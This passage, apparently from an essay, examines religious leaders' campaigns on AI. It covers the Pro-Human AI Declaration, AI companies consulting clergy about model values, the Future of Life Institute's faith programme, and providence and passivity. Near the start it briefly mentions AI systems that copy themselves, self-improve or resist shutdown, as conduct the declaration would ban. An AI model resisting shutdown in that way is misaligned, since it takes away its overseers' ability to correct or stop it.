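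*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) repeats the prohibition and adds that powerful systems must have an off-switch, and that nobody may design an AI system that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown. Highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control would need independent review before anyone developed them, and this would cover models still in internal testing. The 313 organisations now behind it include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, as Dawn reports, along with trade unions and campaign groups from the left and right.

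Religious leaders have been readier to sign calls for a ban than to ask for a slower pace. One explanation is that banning a system that does not yet exist requires nobody to give anything up today, whereas a slowdown would affect products that churchgoers and their employers already use. A slowdown also requires somebody to decide what pace is slow enough, which is a question for engineers.

### What the companies have asked religious leaders

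AI companies have also been approaching religious leaders for help in teaching chatbots right from wrong, as Fauria (2026) describes in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, a report for the Associated Press. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the presentation of Leo's encyclical that these were not questions "a lab can answer". Anthropic says it has met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Meta, Google and Amazon have sent representatives to the Vatican, and Microsoft runs its own programme.

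Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher of religion at Notre Dame, attended a meeting at Anthropic with Christians of several denominations. The company explained its models in simple terms, and then the visitors gave their reactions. The questions ranged from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should use a chatbot to learn to read. Sullivan found the discussion more rigorous than her earlier ones at other companies.

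Others doubt that the companies understand what they are asking for. Sam Altman has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to treating religion as a rule book to extract principles from, because this suits religions built around scriptures and distorts those whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. A simple average would make the problem worse, because Christians and Muslims make up more than half of the world's population and weighting by numbers would heavily favour them. And if one tradition forbids doctors from ever helping a patient to die and another sometimes allows it, an average of the two would be a rule that neither accepts.

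Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, fears that AI "throws it all together" without making sense of any of it. Anthropic responds that it does not want Claude to follow any one tradition and is looking for careful thinking about how good character forms.

Carozza and Keane object to how the companies treat religion, but Fauria's account suggests another problem, which is that the meetings don't seem to restrain the companies. The visitors gave advice, and Fauria mentions no power to see test results, delay a release or publish a dissent. By contrast, Carozza's board can overrule Meta's decisions about individual posts. The meetings also concern which values a model should have, but don't address whether training can reliably give it any values. Anthropic doesn't present the meetings as oversight, but a churchgoer who hears that a company has consulted the Vatican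 might easily think they are.

### The Future of Life Institute's programme

The Future of Life Institute, which was involved in several of these documents, campaigns on AI risk. In 2023 it published an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training of the strongest models for at least six months and drew more than 30,000 signatures. In February 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. Its public claims can go further than its evidence. When its poll found that only 5% of Americans supported unregulated development, Tegmark declared that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence, although some of that 95% may have wanted lighter rules or had no opinion.

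The institute's religious programme, *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, starts from the observation that about 84% of people follow a traditional religion but have little say in how AI develops. It publishes essays by religious thinkers, including Kalman, Chaudhary and Hershock, and organises or supports meetings. In Abuja in November 2024, its staff helped bring together the Christian Council of Nigeria and Jama'atu Nasril Islam, a Muslim umbrella body. The two bodies agreed that religious leaders should guide how Nigeria uses AI. In Nairobi in July 2025, 25 African bishops and archbishops discussed the race to build AGI. Other meetings took place in Haridwar, India, and in Salt Lake City. The institute has also paid for a project to train pastors, imams and religious educators, which the Institute for Security and Technology describes in *IST and AI and Faith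 launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025).

A sceptic could say, with some justification, that the institute produced the religious concern it reports. It hosts the letter to Trump, and Tegmark spoke on a panel with Moore at the event where Moore launched the letter. It also organised the Statement on Superintelligence and promoted the Pro-Human Declaration. Moore or his organisation signed all three documents and the Christian and Jewish statement in Rome, so counting documents exaggerates how many leaders are involved.

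But the religious leaders' views sometimes differ from the institute's. The institute asked for a pause, and two years later the evangelicals told Trump that they opposed a slowdown. Chaudhary argued in his essay that companies exaggerate what they have made, and Hershock wrote about craving instead of takeover. The institute seems to have given religious leaders a platform and a subject, which they have used to say things the institute would not have chosen.

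### Does trust in providence make people passive?

The letter to Trump appeals directly to providence. Its signatories call him "the world's leader now by Divine Providence to also guide AI" and say that God has positioned him "for such a time as this". The phrase comes from the Book of Esther, where the Jewish queen of Persia hesitates to plead with the king for her people's lives. Her cousin Mordecai tells her that if she keeps silent, deliverance will come from somewhere else, but she and her family will perish. He is confident that the Jews will survive and still wants her to act. Evangelicals who quote him can hardly think that trust in God excuses anyone from taking precautions.

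Belief in providence does not have to make people passive. Moore and Kim both lead organisations of Christians who believe that God governs history, and both signed a demand for a prohibition. Muslim and Jewish leaders who signed the Rome Call share that belief. The stories of Umar and the tethered camel also suggest that these doctrines permit a believer to ask for restraint.

The document is weaker evidence about whether its signatories trust God not to let humanity die out, because nobody asked them. Some may believe that God put a president in office but would still let humanity die out.

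The record is even weaker evidence of what most believers think. The signatories are leaders, many with offices in Washington or Rome and experience of lobbying, and several signed because a campaign group had sought them out. Signing a letter also takes very little effort. Believers who trust God to deal with AI, and therefore do nothing, do not write open letters, so they would be missing from this record however many there were. Surveys such as Billet's are a better place to look for them. In that survey, people who expected God to end the world gave less support to extreme action.
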